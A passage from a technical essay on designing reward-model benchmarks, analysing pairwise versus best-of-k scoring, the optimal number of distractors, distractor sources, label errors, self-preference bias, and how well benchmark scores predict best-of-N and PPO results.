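| 75% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 61% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 22% |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 4% |

All-or-nothing accuracy loses more information about weak reward models than about good ones. When a good model fails an item, it has usually ranked the chosen response second, so the exact rank adds little. A weak model might have ranked it second, third or last, and all-or-nothing accuracy doesn't record which. Reciprocal rank falls in between, with 0.32 at 50% pairwise accuracy and 0.21 at 90%.

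These figures assume that the distractors are equally tempting. If the distractors share a mistake, the three comparisons will often have the same result, and there is less to gain from counting them separately. Separate comparisons can still show which kind of distractor caused a failure, as they do in RM-Bench's nine pairs.

Supporters of all-or-nothing scoring can reply that precision isn't the only goal, and that their rule matches best-of-N sampling, where one overrated wrong answer is enough to fail. Reward models with the same pairwise average can differ in how often they fail this way. Suppose two models are tested on 100 four-response items, and each gets 270 of the 300 comparisons right, for a pairwise average of 90%. If the first model's 30 errors are spread over 30 items and the second's are confined to 10, the first passes 70% of the items and the second passes 90%. If they were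 used to select from those same sets of answers, the first model would give users a wrong answer three times as often.

This reply is strongest when the reward model's job is to pick a single answer, but some training methods also use the lowest-ranked answer. To train a language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, ReVeR's developers had each reward model pick the best and worst of eight sampled responses. A correct answer ranked second is left out of the pair, but if it is ranked last, the language model learns to avoid it. All-or-nothing accuracy treats both errors the same, so a developer who plans to train this way should also look at the pairwise average or the reciprocal rank.

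## How many wrong answers an item needs

Malik and colleagues used three wrong answers for most of their items, and Kim and colleagues used nine. Extra wrong answers make an item harder, which helps when reward models pass nearly every item but hurts when they fail nearly every item. The best number therefore depends on how good the models are and how much work the builder can put into finding prompts and checking responses.

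### How accuracy falls as distractors are added

In the choice model from the discussion of error bars, a reward model whose odds of preferring the correct answer to any one distractor are $o$ to 1 passes a best-of-k item with probability $o/(o+k-1)$. The last two columns of the table show the results of a common shortcut, which multiplies the pairwise accuracies as if the comparisons were independent.

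| Accuracy on pairs | Four responses | Ten responses | Four responses, shortcut | Ten responses, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 10% | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 75% | 50% | 25% | 42% | 8% |
| 90% | 75% | 50% | 73% | 39% |

As with random scores, the shortcut gives too low an estimate because all the comparisons share one chosen response. For a strong model, the error is small on items with four responses but large on items with ten.

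The result of converting a best-of-k score back into a pairwise one depends on how the comparisons are assumed to be related. ArmoRM's 20.5% on RewardMATH corresponds to winning 84% of comparisons if they are independent, but only 70% under the choice model.

The choice model assumes that the distractors are equally tempting and that the random errors in the responses' scores are independent. Distractors that share a mistake break the second assumption.

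The pass rate also depends on how the errors are distributed. The choice model implies a slightly lopsided distribution. If the errors followed a bell curve instead, a model that is right on 90% of pairs would pass 78% of four-response items and 61% of ten-response items, so the 50% in the table is a rough guide.

### The most informative number for one reward model

Let $P$ be the probability of passing an item. In the choice model, $P$ changes with the log-odds at a rate of $P(1-P)$, which is also the variance of a pass-or-fail result. The item's information about the log-odds, the measure used above to compare scoring rules, is therefore $P(1-P)$.

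This is largest when $P$ is one half, so an item says most about a reward model that passes it half the time. Setting $o/(o+k-1)$ equal to ½ gives

$$k = 1 + o$$

A model that is right on 75% of pairs has odds of 3 to 1, so its best k is 4. At 90%, the odds are 9 to 1 and the best k is 10. These values don't need to be exact, because any pass rate between 30% and 70% gives at least 84% of the maximum information.

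The best number of responses per item, k, can change quickly. In RewardMATH's October 2024 results, Internlm2-7b-reward led the reward models with 37.3%, which implies odds of about 5 to 1 and a best k of about 6. The best k for ArmoRM was between 3 and 4, so ten responses were more than ideal for both models. Two months later, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B scored 68.5%, which implies a best k of about 21.

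Items with many wrong answers are particularly poor at measuring bad reward models. *Confidence as a Reward* lists several models that score below the 10% chance baseline on RewardMATH, which has ten responses per item. The lowest-scoring trained model, GRM-gemma-2B, gets 5.0%, only 5 points below chance. Under the choice model, it would get 32% on pairs, which is 18 points below chance and an obvious sign that it tends to score wrong solutions above correct ones.

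At the other extreme, the best score on RewardBench 2's Focus domain, 98.4%, implies odds of about 185 to 1. Each item would need about 185 distractors of the same quality before that reward model failed half the items. A single distractor that it scored above the correct answer half the time would have the same effect.

### More responses or more prompts

The rule $k = 1 + o$ treats a ten-response item as if it cost no more than a pair. If the budget instead covers a fixed number of responses, the quantity to maximize is the information per response, $P(1-P)/k$. Under the choice model, it is largest at

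$$k = 1 + \frac{\sqrt{1+8o}-1}{4}$$

The table rounds this to the best whole number.

| Accuracy on pairs | Best k for a fixed number of items | Best k for a fixed number of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 3 |
| 95% | 20 | 4 |
| 98% | 50 | 6 |

For the 90% model, ten-response items give 0.025 units of information per response, compared with 0.045 for pairs and 0.050 for three-response items. A builder who can check only a fixed number of responses therefore gets just over half as much information from ten-response items as from pairs.

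The guessing model gives similarly small values of k. If a reward model can judge a share $s$ of the items and guesses on the rest, the best k for a fixed total number of responses is $1 + 1/\sqrt{s}$. A reward model that is right on 75% of pairs can judge half the items, and two or three responses per item are equally good. At 90% on pairs, two are best. Extra distractors matter less as reward models improve, because there are fewer lucky guesses to remove, whereas in the choice model they matter more.

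Finding prompts also takes work, which favours items with more responses. If finding a suitable prompt takes as much work as checking four responses, the best k under the choice model rises from 2 to 3 for the 75% model and from 3 to 5 for the 90% model. Four responses per item would be a sensible compromise for a benchmark that had to test both.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this trade-off in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the standard of quality and the other nine as imperfect approximations of it. They used every model to improve a language model, once through best-of-N sampling and once through PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. They then compared how well different kinds of test predicted the quality of the results.

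Increasing the number of responses per prompt from two to five raised the rank correlation between accuracy and results from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N sampling and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These gains are small, but the correlation's spread across 64 randomly drawn test sets also fell, from 0.039 to 0.015 for best-of-N sampling and from 0.047 to 0.018 for PPO. Some improvement is expected because the larger sets contained two and a half times as many responses.

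Wen and colleagues therefore also held the total number of responses constant. Adding responses to each prompt generally worked better than adding prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test sets grew. The pattern held when they replaced the language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct.

They then fixed the labelling budget. A simulated labeller with some random error sorted the responses by comparing two at a time, and each comparison counted towards the budget. More responses per prompt still helped best-of-N sampling, but with a small budget the benefit soon faded. For PPO, more responses gave no significant advantage.

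The equal-size result seems to contradict the calculation above, which favours short items. This is probably because Wen and colleagues compared every response in a set with every other. Ten responses give five comparisons when split into pairs, and 20 when split into two sets of five. Two best-of-5 items would give only eight, because a best-of-k item compares only the correct answer with each distractor. The experiment is therefore better evidence for ranking several responses than for testing one correct answer against several wrong ones.

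The scoring rule also affects the trade-off. With the pairwise average, a four-response item yields about 0.057 units of information per response for the 90% model, roughly a quarter more than a pair. With all-or-nothing scoring it yields 0.047, hardly more than a pair. A builder who includes three distractors should therefore record all three comparisons.

### Why exam designers often settle on three options

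Designers of exams for people have also had to choose how many options to give each item, and have studied the question for decades. *Test Reliability as a Function of the Number of Choices Per Item* (Coward and Lord, 1950) examines how the number of options affects reliability, the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions of a test. *Optimal Number of Choices Per Item* (Lord, 1976; journal version 1977) compares two existing ways of finding the best number with two new ones.

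In 1964 the psychologist Amos Tversky made a mathematical case for three options, given a fixed total number of options in the test. One way to see the argument is to count the patterns of answers that a test-taker could give. With 60 options in total, the possibilities are:

| Options per question | Questions | Possible answer patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 1.07 billion |
| 3 | 20 | 3.49 billion |
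| 4 | 15 | 1.07 billion |
| 10 | 6 | 1 million |

With more patterns, test-takers can differ in more ways. But counting patterns assumes they are all equally useful, and an exam score usually depends only on how many answers are right. The count also leaves out how good the test-takers are, which determines the best number in the choice model.

Budescu and Nevo, in *Optimal Number of Options*, point out that all such models, including Lord's, assume that testing time is proportional to both the number of questions and the number of options per question. Halving the options would then allow twice as many questions, but this ignores the time it takes to read the question itself. The assumption also fails for reward model tests when prompts are expensive, which raises the best number of options per prompt.

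The practical evidence also favours three options. Michael Rodriguez's 2005 meta-analysis combined 27 studies published over 80 years. On average, cutting four or five options to three had little or no effect on how hard the questions were, how well they separated strong test-takers from weak ones, or how reliable the scores were. Rodriguez's practical reason for recommending one correct option and two plausible distractors is that "in most cases, only three are feasible" (quoted in Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?*, 2018).

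### Distractors that nobody picks

In *How Many Options is Enough for a Multiple-Choice Test Item?*, Haladyna and Downing (1993) found that questions seldom contain more than three useful options. Exam writers run out of plausible mistakes, and almost nobody chooses the options they add after that. A four-option question with two such options is in effect a two-option question.

Under the choice model, adding a weak distractor makes an item only slightly harder. Suppose a reward model prefers the correct answer to one distractor with odds of 3 to 1, and to each of two others with odds of 99 to 1. It would pass 75% of items with only the first distractor and about 74% of items with all three. If all three were as strong as the first, it would pass 50%.

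Several things change when the test-taker is a reward model that scores each response separately:

- A person's answer shows only which option they picked. A reward model gives every distractor a score, so the tester can see which ones came close even when the model passes the item.
- Unused options take up exam time. A reward model can score an extra response in moments, and the main cost is confirming beforehand that the response is wrong.
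- A person can eliminate options or find a clue in one of them. For the reward model, adding or removing a distractor can't change any other response's score.

A builder can run a draft benchmark on a range of reward models and count how many score each wrong answer above the correct one. If none does, removing that wrong answer leaves every result unchanged. The range should include both strong and weak models, since different models may give high scores to different mistakes. A future model with an unusual bias may still score some of the removable answers above the correct one, which is a reason to keep those that builders have already checked.

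Generative judges that see all the responses together are more like people taking a multiple-choice exam, and longer lists give them more positions to be biased towards. *ABCD* (2026) found that, on a language-model exam with ten options per question, even small changes in the position of the correct answer substantially reduced many models' accuracy.

### MMLU-Pro's move from four options to ten

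That exam, MMLU-Pro, is a useful parallel because it was a response to the same problem, saturation. The original MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, with four options per question. By mid-2024 the leading language models were scoring between 86% and 88% on it. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) increased the number of options to ten, with GPT-4-Turbo writing the six additional distractors. Reviewers then removed distractors that turned out to be correct. About 83% of the 12,032 questions kept all ten options, and the average per question is 9.47.

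Models' accuracy was 16% to 33% lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. GPT-4o's score fell from 87.4% to 72.6%, while its lead over GPT-4-Turbo grew from about 1 point to 9. Scores also depended less on the wording of the prompt, varying by 2% across 24 prompt styles instead of 4–5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that MMLU-Pro separates models better.

But the team also changed the questions, as *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) notes. They removed 5,886 questions that more than four of eight small language models had answered correctly, and added university-level problems, many requiring calculation, from three other sources. The fall in scores therefore reflects both the additional options and the harder questions.

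The two models give very different estimates of how much the options contributed. The choice model predicts 71% with 9.47 options from GPT-4o's MMLU score, close to the actual 72.6%. The guessing model predicts 85%, because few of GPT-4o's correct answers on MMLU would have been lucky guesses. The close match isn't good evidence for the choice model, because its prediction doesn't account for the effect of the harder questions.

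Extra options alone would increase GPT-4o's 1-point lead over GPT-4-Turbo to about 2 points under the choice model and 1.2 points under the guessing model, well short of the observed 9. Most of the increase therefore probably came from the new mix of questions, perhaps because GPT-4o is much better at the reasoning they require. A test builder who copied only the ten options might get lower scores without separating the models much more.

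### How to measure the effect of k on its own

A cleaner test would vary the number of wrong answers and keep the prompts, chosen responses and reward models the same. None of the reward model results described so far comes from such a test.

Exam researchers have used several designs that come closer. Trevisan, Sax and Michael (1994), in *Estimating the Optimum Number of Options Per Item*, began with a two-option test and systematically added options, whereas earlier studies had used data from five-option questions to build shorter ones. Guo, Zu and Kyllonen (2018), in *A Simulation-Based Method for Finding the Optimal Number of Options*, started from an eight-option test and simulated versions with fewer options. They had to model what people would have picked if their preferred option had been missing.

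*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes MMLU-Robust, which adds plausible distractors to MMLU-Pro questions step by step. It is used to study what happens inside a language model as the questions it answers become less like its training data. The same method would work for reward models.

Removing distractors is even simpler for a reward model that scores each response separately, because the remaining responses already have scores. Nearly all of the 1,763 items outside RewardBench 2's Ties domain could be used this way as four-response items. A tester would run each reward model once, save the four scores for each item, and use them to calculate the results for smaller sets.

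Suppose the chosen response outscores $b$ of the three distractors. If the tester keeps $j$ distractors at random, the probability that the model passes the shortened item is

$$\frac{\binom{b}{j}}{\binom{3}{j}}$$

The numerator counts the sets of $j$ distractors that the chosen response beats completely, and the denominator counts all the sets of that size.

| Distractors outscored | Pair | Three responses | Four responses |
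|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A tester can measure accuracy for each number of wrong answers by randomly removing some from every item and averaging over all items. This requires no new responses or labels. The removal has to be random because always dropping the easiest wrong answer would make the remaining ones harder on average as well as fewer.

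The resulting curve would test the choice model directly. If a reward model is right on 90% of the pairs, the choice model predicts 82% with three responses and 75% with four. If the actual results are 88% and 87%, either the distractors mostly repeat one another or a few prompts are hard for the reward model whatever distractors they have. In both cases, the builder would probably learn more from new prompts than from a fourth or fifth distractor.

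To find the best k for comparing reward models, the tester would also need the gap between the models at each k, divided by the standard error of that gap. For this step, the tester should draw one random set of distractors per item, because averaging over all possible sets uses information that a real pairwise test wouldn't have. Dividing this ratio by the square root of k then adjusts for the number of responses, since more responses per item mean fewer items on the same checking budget.

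A judge that picks from a list may base its choice on the whole list, so the tester can't use the saved scores to work out how it would behave with fewer responses. The tester would have to run that judge again on the shortened items, shuffling the responses each time.

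## How the source of the wrong answers changes the test

A test builder can get wrong answers by waiting for language models to make mistakes, telling them to make mistakes, or having them answer a different question. This choice affects how hard the items are, which reward models they favour, how many labels are wrong and which prompts end up in the test.

### Distractors that share a flaw

Suppose a reward model detects any given flaw 90% of the time. If an item's three wrong answers have different flaws, and the model detects each one independently, it passes 0.9³, or 73%, of such items. If all three have the same flaw, a model that detects it in one answer detects it in the others, so it passes 90% of items, the same as with one wrong answer. The extra wrong answers then only make it harder to pass by guessing.

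RewardBench 2's Focus domain comes close to the second case because its distractors answer altered versions of the user's question. A reward model can reject all three distractors by checking whether each response answers the original question. The top model in the paper's table scored 98.4%, failing 8 of the 495 items. That score would require winning 99.5% of comparisons if they were independent, but only 98.4% if the three in each item always had the same result.

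Factuality distractors vary more. In a sample item about the difference between Test and one-day cricket, one distractor includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus", another has a 90-minute limit on each innings, and the last has a minimum of four innings for each Test team. Spotting one error doesn't help with the others, because each requires different knowledge. That may partly explain why the best Factuality score is 11 points below the best Focus score.

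Test builders can plan for variety in the wrong answers. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026), the prompt for writing exam distractors warns against options that duplicate or closely resemble each other. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), which tests reward models on the work of tool-using AI agents, takes its wrong answers from three sources: mistakes agents made on their own, rule-based changes such as a dropped constraint or a wrong budget, and small edits that add one weakness to a high-scoring attempt. An item with one distractor from each source would be less likely to repeat the same flaw.

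### Natural and induced errors

Malik and colleagues tested the effect of the source by building several versions of the Factuality domain, in which the wrong responses were all natural, all induced, or a mix of the two. Natural wrong responses contained errors that a language model made while answering normally. Induced ones came from a model whose system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's question, told it to make subtle factual errors.

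The all-natural version was the hardest for reward models. Malik and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reward models are good at detecting induced errors, though they don't say how large the difference was. The result supports the objection in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that induced errors differ from the errors reward models encounter in use.

There are two other possible explanations for the extra difficulty of an all-natural version. It can only use prompts on which language models went wrong without being told to, and those prompts are probably harder. Its labels may also be less reliable, because an induced error comes from a model told to get something wrong, whereas a natural response counts as inaccurate only because GPT-4o judged it so. If GPT-4o was sometimes mistaken, some of the extra difficulty comes from label error. A cleaner comparison would use the same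 prompts for both kinds of error and have people check the responses.

Within these versions, Malik and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing the four responses. One picked at random from the accurate and inaccurate responses of a mixed pool of models, and the other took all four from the same model. Neither method made the test clearly harder. Reward models' scores on the different constructions correlated above 0.85, which the researchers read as a sign that neither method would unfairly favour particular reward models.

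A correlation of 0.85 still allows some reordering. The 21 reward models in the paper's main table have Factuality scores with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. If the correlation among them were exactly 0.85, predicting a model's score from its score on another construction would typically be off by about 3 points, partly because of sampling error. A difference of this size could swap models that are next to each other on a leaderboard, but it wouldn't make a bad reward model look good.

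Natural errors alone would have produced too few items, so the final domain combines 213 natural and 269 induced cases, chosen at random from the mixed pool. Induced errors are the majority, which probably makes the domain easier than an all-natural one.

### When all four responses should come from one model

Mixing models does more harm in the precise instruction-following domain, where a response has to answer the question well and obey a constraint. Suppose the pool contains equal numbers of responses from a strong model that obeys a constraint 40% of the time and a weak one that obeys it 10% of the time. If responses were drawn at random, 80% of the chosen responses would come from the strong model, but only 40% of the distractors would.

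A reward model that always scored the strong model's text higher and otherwise guessed would pass about 45% of the items without checking the constraint. That happens to match the median score in RewardBench 2's table. If all four responses came from one model, the same strategy would pass 25%.

Mixing responses from different models can also make the label doubtful, when the weak model obeys the constraint and the strong one doesn't. Malik and colleagues therefore consider same-model sets essential in this domain. Factuality has less of this conflict, since a factual error makes a response worse whichever model wrote it.

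For safety, ordinary sampling gave plenty of correct responses but few wrong ones, because most recent language models decline the requests they should. Malik and colleagues therefore widened the pool to 12 models, including the tiny Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct and dolphin-2.0-mistral-7b, which they describe as intentionally low in safety. They also used system prompts to get models that would otherwise refuse to comply.

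This makes the items easier in ways that have little to do with safety. A response from a very small model may be badly written as well as harmful, so a reward model can reject it for the writing alone. The distractors also tend to share a flaw. In one sample item, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun. The chosen response apologizes and declines, while all three distractors give instructions, so any reward model that favours refusals passes.

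### Reward models favour their own base model's text

Malik and colleagues checked whether reward models prefer text from their base model, the language model each was trained from. They collected responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, then ranked the responses with reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen.

A Llama-based reward model might rank Llama's responses highly simply because they are good, so the team compared how different reward models ranked the same responses. Reward models ranked text from their own base model, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it remained when the team separated reward models by training data. Training data also had a separate effect. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which includes Tulu's responses, ranked Tulu's text higher than those trained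 on another dataset did.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses the same logic for language models judging medical answers. Its main measure of bias is the average rank that outside judges give an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. A model that writes strong answers therefore doesn't get a high bias score just for ranking them highly.

The direction of self-preference bias varies among generative judges. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that 8 favoured their own text, 9 ranked it too low and 3 showed no significant bias. Better reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), two reasoning models gave their own responses higher win rates than the reference judgments did.

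A mixed pool spreads out the bias. In the choice model from the discussion of error bars, a reward model that is right on 90% of pairs gives the chosen response a weight of 9 and each distractor a weight of 1. Suppose it also multiplies the weight of its base model's text by an invented factor of 1.5.

| Responses written by the base model | Items passed |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Only the chosen response | 82% |
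| Only one distractor | 72% |
| All four | 75% |

If the base model writes one response per item and is equally likely to write any of the four, the average is 74.5%, so the gains and losses almost cancel. If it always writes the chosen response, the reward model gains 7 points. Same-model sets avoid the problem within each item because all four responses get the same boost.

RewardMATH is more vulnerable to style bias. GPT-4 rewrote all of its correct solutions, while its wrong ones came from 14 models, so a judge that favours GPT-4's style has an advantage. Adding more wrong solutions won't remove that advantage.

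RewardBench 2 draws its responses from mixed but unbalanced pools of models. Of the nine models that supplied Factuality responses, four are versions of Llama 3.1 or Tulu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1. If these four wrote a larger share of the chosen responses than of the distractors, Llama-based reward models would score slightly higher. GPT-4o both wrote responses and sorted them into accurate and inaccurate, so any bias towards or against its own text could also affect the labels.

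### How label errors accumulate

Each added distractor is another chance for an acceptable answer to count as wrong. If a share $e$ of distractors are in fact acceptable, and these errors are independent, the share of items with at least one is

$$1-(1-e)^{k-1}$$

The table uses $e$ = 3%. The last two columns show the expected scores of a perfect reward model, assuming it ranks equally good responses in random order.

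| Responses per item | Flawed items | All-or-nothing accuracy | Pairwise average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 8.7% | 95.6% | 98.5% |
| 10 | 24.0% | 87.5% | 98.5% |

The same 3% error rate lowers a perfect reward model's score by 12.5 points on ten-response items under the all-or-nothing rule. The pairwise average doesn't depend on $k$, because one bad distractor affects only one comparison. Fewer items would be flawed if the errors were concentrated in a few ambiguous prompts.

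MMLU-Pro shows how a new option can spoil a question. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) describes a question about the most common way for a virus to kill a cell. The original four options included the official answer, that the virus triggers the cell's self-destruct process. GPT-4-Turbo later added more options, including that the cell bursts as the virus multiplies, which is also defensible.

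The two-judge check on Factuality only partly protects against this. Asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the most accurate of the four responses tests whether the chosen response is the best, not whether each distractor is wrong. If one distractor is as accurate as the chosen response, Claude will still pick the chosen response about half the time, and the item will stay. If 8.7% of the items were flawed at first, and the roughly 30% of items that the team removed included half of the flawed ones, about 6% of the remaining items would still be flawed. Asking Claude about each response separately would catch more flawed items.

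The math items went through a stricter check. Eight models each wrote five solutions per problem, and the most common answer was provisionally treated as correct. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then marked which solutions matched that answer. Because both steps can fail, people verified every item.

Land and Bikel looked for the errors that remained. They gave items from seven benchmarks to 114 models, six of them reward models, and fitted a formula from exam research to the results:

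$$P = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

$P$ is the probability that a model agrees with the label, $\theta$ is its ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty. The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases, and $a$ sets how steeply. The lower limit $c$ allows for guessing, and $d$ is the agreement expected from an extremely able model. For each item, they compared a fit with $d$ = 1 to one with $d$ = 0. They flagged the item as a likely error if the second fit was better, because that meant stronger models agreed with the label less often.

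| RewardBench 2 domain | Check on the labels | Items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Two language models had to agree | 10% |
| Precise instruction following | Programs checked the constraint, people checked quality | 21% |
| Math | Majority vote, then people checked every item | 9% |
| Safety | GPT-4o applied rubrics, then people reviewed items | 7% |
| Focus | People checked the method, not every item | 10% |

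If acceptable distractors caused all the flagged Focus items, and each distractor's acceptability was independent of the others', about 3.5% of the distractors would be acceptable, so the 3% in the earlier calculation is plausible. Malik and colleagues say they checked every Safety item by hand, but Land and Bikel say roughly half were checked that way.

Manual review didn't catch everything in Math. In one item, the solver has to rearrange an equation with two constants, $c$ and $C$. The chosen solution mixes them up, but a rejected one handles them correctly. Every generative model in the study disagreed with the label.

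In precise instruction following, the usual problem was that the chosen response obeyed the constraint literally while a rejected one better served the constraint's purpose. Some of the apparent room for improvement in this domain, the hardest in RewardBench 2, may therefore be due to labeling errors.

A flagged item may still be correctly labelled, because this method can't distinguish a wrong label from a correctly labelled question that strong models get wrong. GPT-5.4 reviewed the flagged items across all the benchmarks and judged 81% of them mislabelled or a matter of taste. The method also flagged six science questions that experts had checked. Error counts also depend on how the errors are confirmed. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited the test pairs of HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences. One language model confirmed 191 errors, but at least two of three models agreed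 on 118, and all three agreed on 38.

More distractors do not always mean more bad labels, because how builders make the responses can matter more than how many they include. Land and Bikel flagged 1 to 3% of the mathematics pairs in RM-Bench but 32% of its hard chat pairs, where the short version of the correct answer is often too brief to be useful.

Wrong labels can also reward a model for agreeing with them. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. In Malik and colleagues' results, it failed only 8 Focus items, so it must have agreed with at least 34 of the 42 labels Land and Bikel flagged there. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it to them, but they couldn't check because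 the data isn't public. The model may also just share the benchmarks' labelling habits.

### Which prompts survive

A best-of-4 item needs one right answer and three wrong ones. If nearly all the models in the pool answer a prompt correctly, there aren't enough wrong answers, and if none of them do, there is no right answer. The test therefore excludes prompts that are very easy or very hard for the pool.

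The table shows the chance that 40 sampled answers include enough correct and enough wrong ones, assuming the answers are independent and each has the same chance of being correct. Malik and colleagues drew 40 answers per Math prompt.

| Chance that an answer is correct | Usable for a pair | Usable with four responses | Usable with ten responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 33% | 1% | 0% |
| 95% | 87% | 32% | 0% |
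| 80% | 100% | 99% | 41% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| 1% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Requiring more wrong answers per item removes easy prompts but almost no hard ones, because each item still needs only one right answer. A benchmark with ten responses per item can therefore be harder than one with pairs partly because its questions are harder. A comparison of the two formats has to use the same prompts to separate the effect of the extra wrong answers from the effect of this selection.

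Using a wider pool of models keeps some easy prompts in the test, because weak models get them wrong. RewardMATH has 483 problems from a set of 500. But the easy prompts kept this way have the same problem as Safety. Strong models write most of the right answers and weak models write most of the wrong ones, so a reward model can pass by favoring answers that read as if a stronger model wrote them.

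Induced errors also let a test include easy prompts, because a strong model can write a wrong answer to a question it would normally get right. A test limited to natural errors has realistic mistakes but leaves out many everyday questions that language models usually answer well. Reward models still have to score answers to those questions in practice, and a rare mistake on one can reach many users.

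Some builders deliberately select pairs by difficulty. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025) used three small models to sort pairs into easy, medium and hard, and kept mainly the medium ones. Pairs that were hard for the small models were also relatively hard for other models, so the method does control difficulty. Because of this selection, a score of 70% doesn't mean that the reward model would be right on 70% of ordinary requests.

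## Whether the format predicts performance in use

To help a developer choose a reward model, a benchmark only has to rank reward models by the results they would give in use. Its scores don't need to match success rates on ordinary requests. The ranking by results can differ between best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, and so can the kind of test that predicts it.

### Why selection and training need different things

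Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the reward model's scores. A reward model that always ranks better answers above worse ones therefore picks the best of the N answers every time, even if the scores differ by only a thousandth of a point.

Reinforcement learning also uses the distances between scores. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) notes that common algorithms, including PPO, use the normalized difference between an answer's score and a baseline. If all the answers to a prompt score nearly the same, the language model has little to learn from. Malik and colleagues cite *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that both the accuracy and the variance of the scores affect training.

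A reward model that ranks answers perfectly can still perform worse in use than another reward model. In an invented example, a language model gives one of three answers to a prompt, each a third of the time, and two reward models score the answers.

| Answer | True quality | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.9 |
| Good | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

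Model A ranks the three answers correctly, while model B swaps the top two. Given all three, A selects the excellent answer and B selects the good one. If a test item uses the excellent answer as the chosen response, A passes and B fails.

In training, PPO usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ is its score and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the best the training can reach is

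$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The original language model has an average quality of 0.63. With $\beta$ = 0.05, the value in Malik and colleagues' main PPO runs, optimal training raises average quality to 0.70 with reward model A and 0.91 with reward model B. The improvement is smaller with A because its scores are so close together that the penalty outweighs most of the reward gained from better responses.

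Multiplying A's scores by 100 would solve the problem here, and many training set-ups rescale scores for this reason. But multiplying all scores by the same number doesn't help when a reward model spreads its scores widely on some prompts and hardly at all on others. Accuracy on pairs or best-of-k items can't reveal this weakness, because it depends only on which answer scored highest.

*Discretizing Reward Models* describes the opposite problem, oversensitivity, in which a reward model gives clearly different scores to equally good answers. Training then pushes the language model towards one of those answers for no good reason. Items with only one correct answer can't be used to detect this either, but RewardBench 2's Ties domain can.

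### Predicting the results of best-of-N sampling

Zhou and colleagues compared reward models' results on RMB with how well the models selected from five responses to a prompt. The five responses came either from one language model or from five different ones. Each reward model picked the response it scored highest, and the team measured the quality of the picks on MixEval (questions with reference answers), Arena-Hard (difficult requests for help) and AdvBench (harmful requests).

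The team then compared the reward models' order on these tests with their order on RMB, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. RMB's results correlated positively with performance in selection. The correlation was generally better for its lists than for its pairs, and it was poor for the original RewardBench.

RMB's lists and pairs share a pool of prompts and responses, but they don't contain the same comparisons. For the pairs, Zhou and colleagues kept only responses whose ratings differed by less than 2.5 points.

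The small number of reward models is a bigger limitation. The check covered only models that output scores, and RMB's table has eight. With eight models, a measured correlation of 0.7 would be compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.94. RMB's lists and pairs also rank these models in nearly the same order on helpfulness, so a small difference in how well the two formats predict selection could easily be due to chance.

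Malik and colleagues ran a much larger check, with 113 reward models. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model from Ai2, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing tests of mathematics, coding, general reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and chat. Each reward model picked one answer per prompt, and the team averaged the results. These averages correlated at 0.87 with scores on RewardBench 2.

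The Factuality domain correlated most strongly with the results, and the Math domain predicted mathematics and coding especially well. Focus and Ties predicted less, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the seven tests not directly measuring those skills. Focus may also predict little because most good reward models score above 90% on it.

Two choices affect how far the 0.87 correlation applies. The team used a fairly weak language model because stronger ones answered too many prompts correctly, which left little for the reward models to improve. The team also included reward models with a wide range of benchmark scores, which tends to raise a correlation, whereas a developer is more likely to be choosing among several good reward models.

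### What the four-response format added

RewardBench 2 predicts selection with a correlation of 0.87, but its format may not be the reason. The benchmark also has new prompts, new domains and more careful labels than its predecessor. Testing how well pairs of one correct and one wrong answer predict the same results would help show what the format contributed.

Malik and colleagues published enough data for a rough answer. For 17 of the reward models they trained, they list best-of-16 results alongside scores on RewardBench 2 and four other tests. The table shows correlations calculated from these figures, with and without the three deliberately weak reward models.

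| Test | Format | Correlation, all 17 | Correlation, 14 without the weak ones |
|---|---|---|---|
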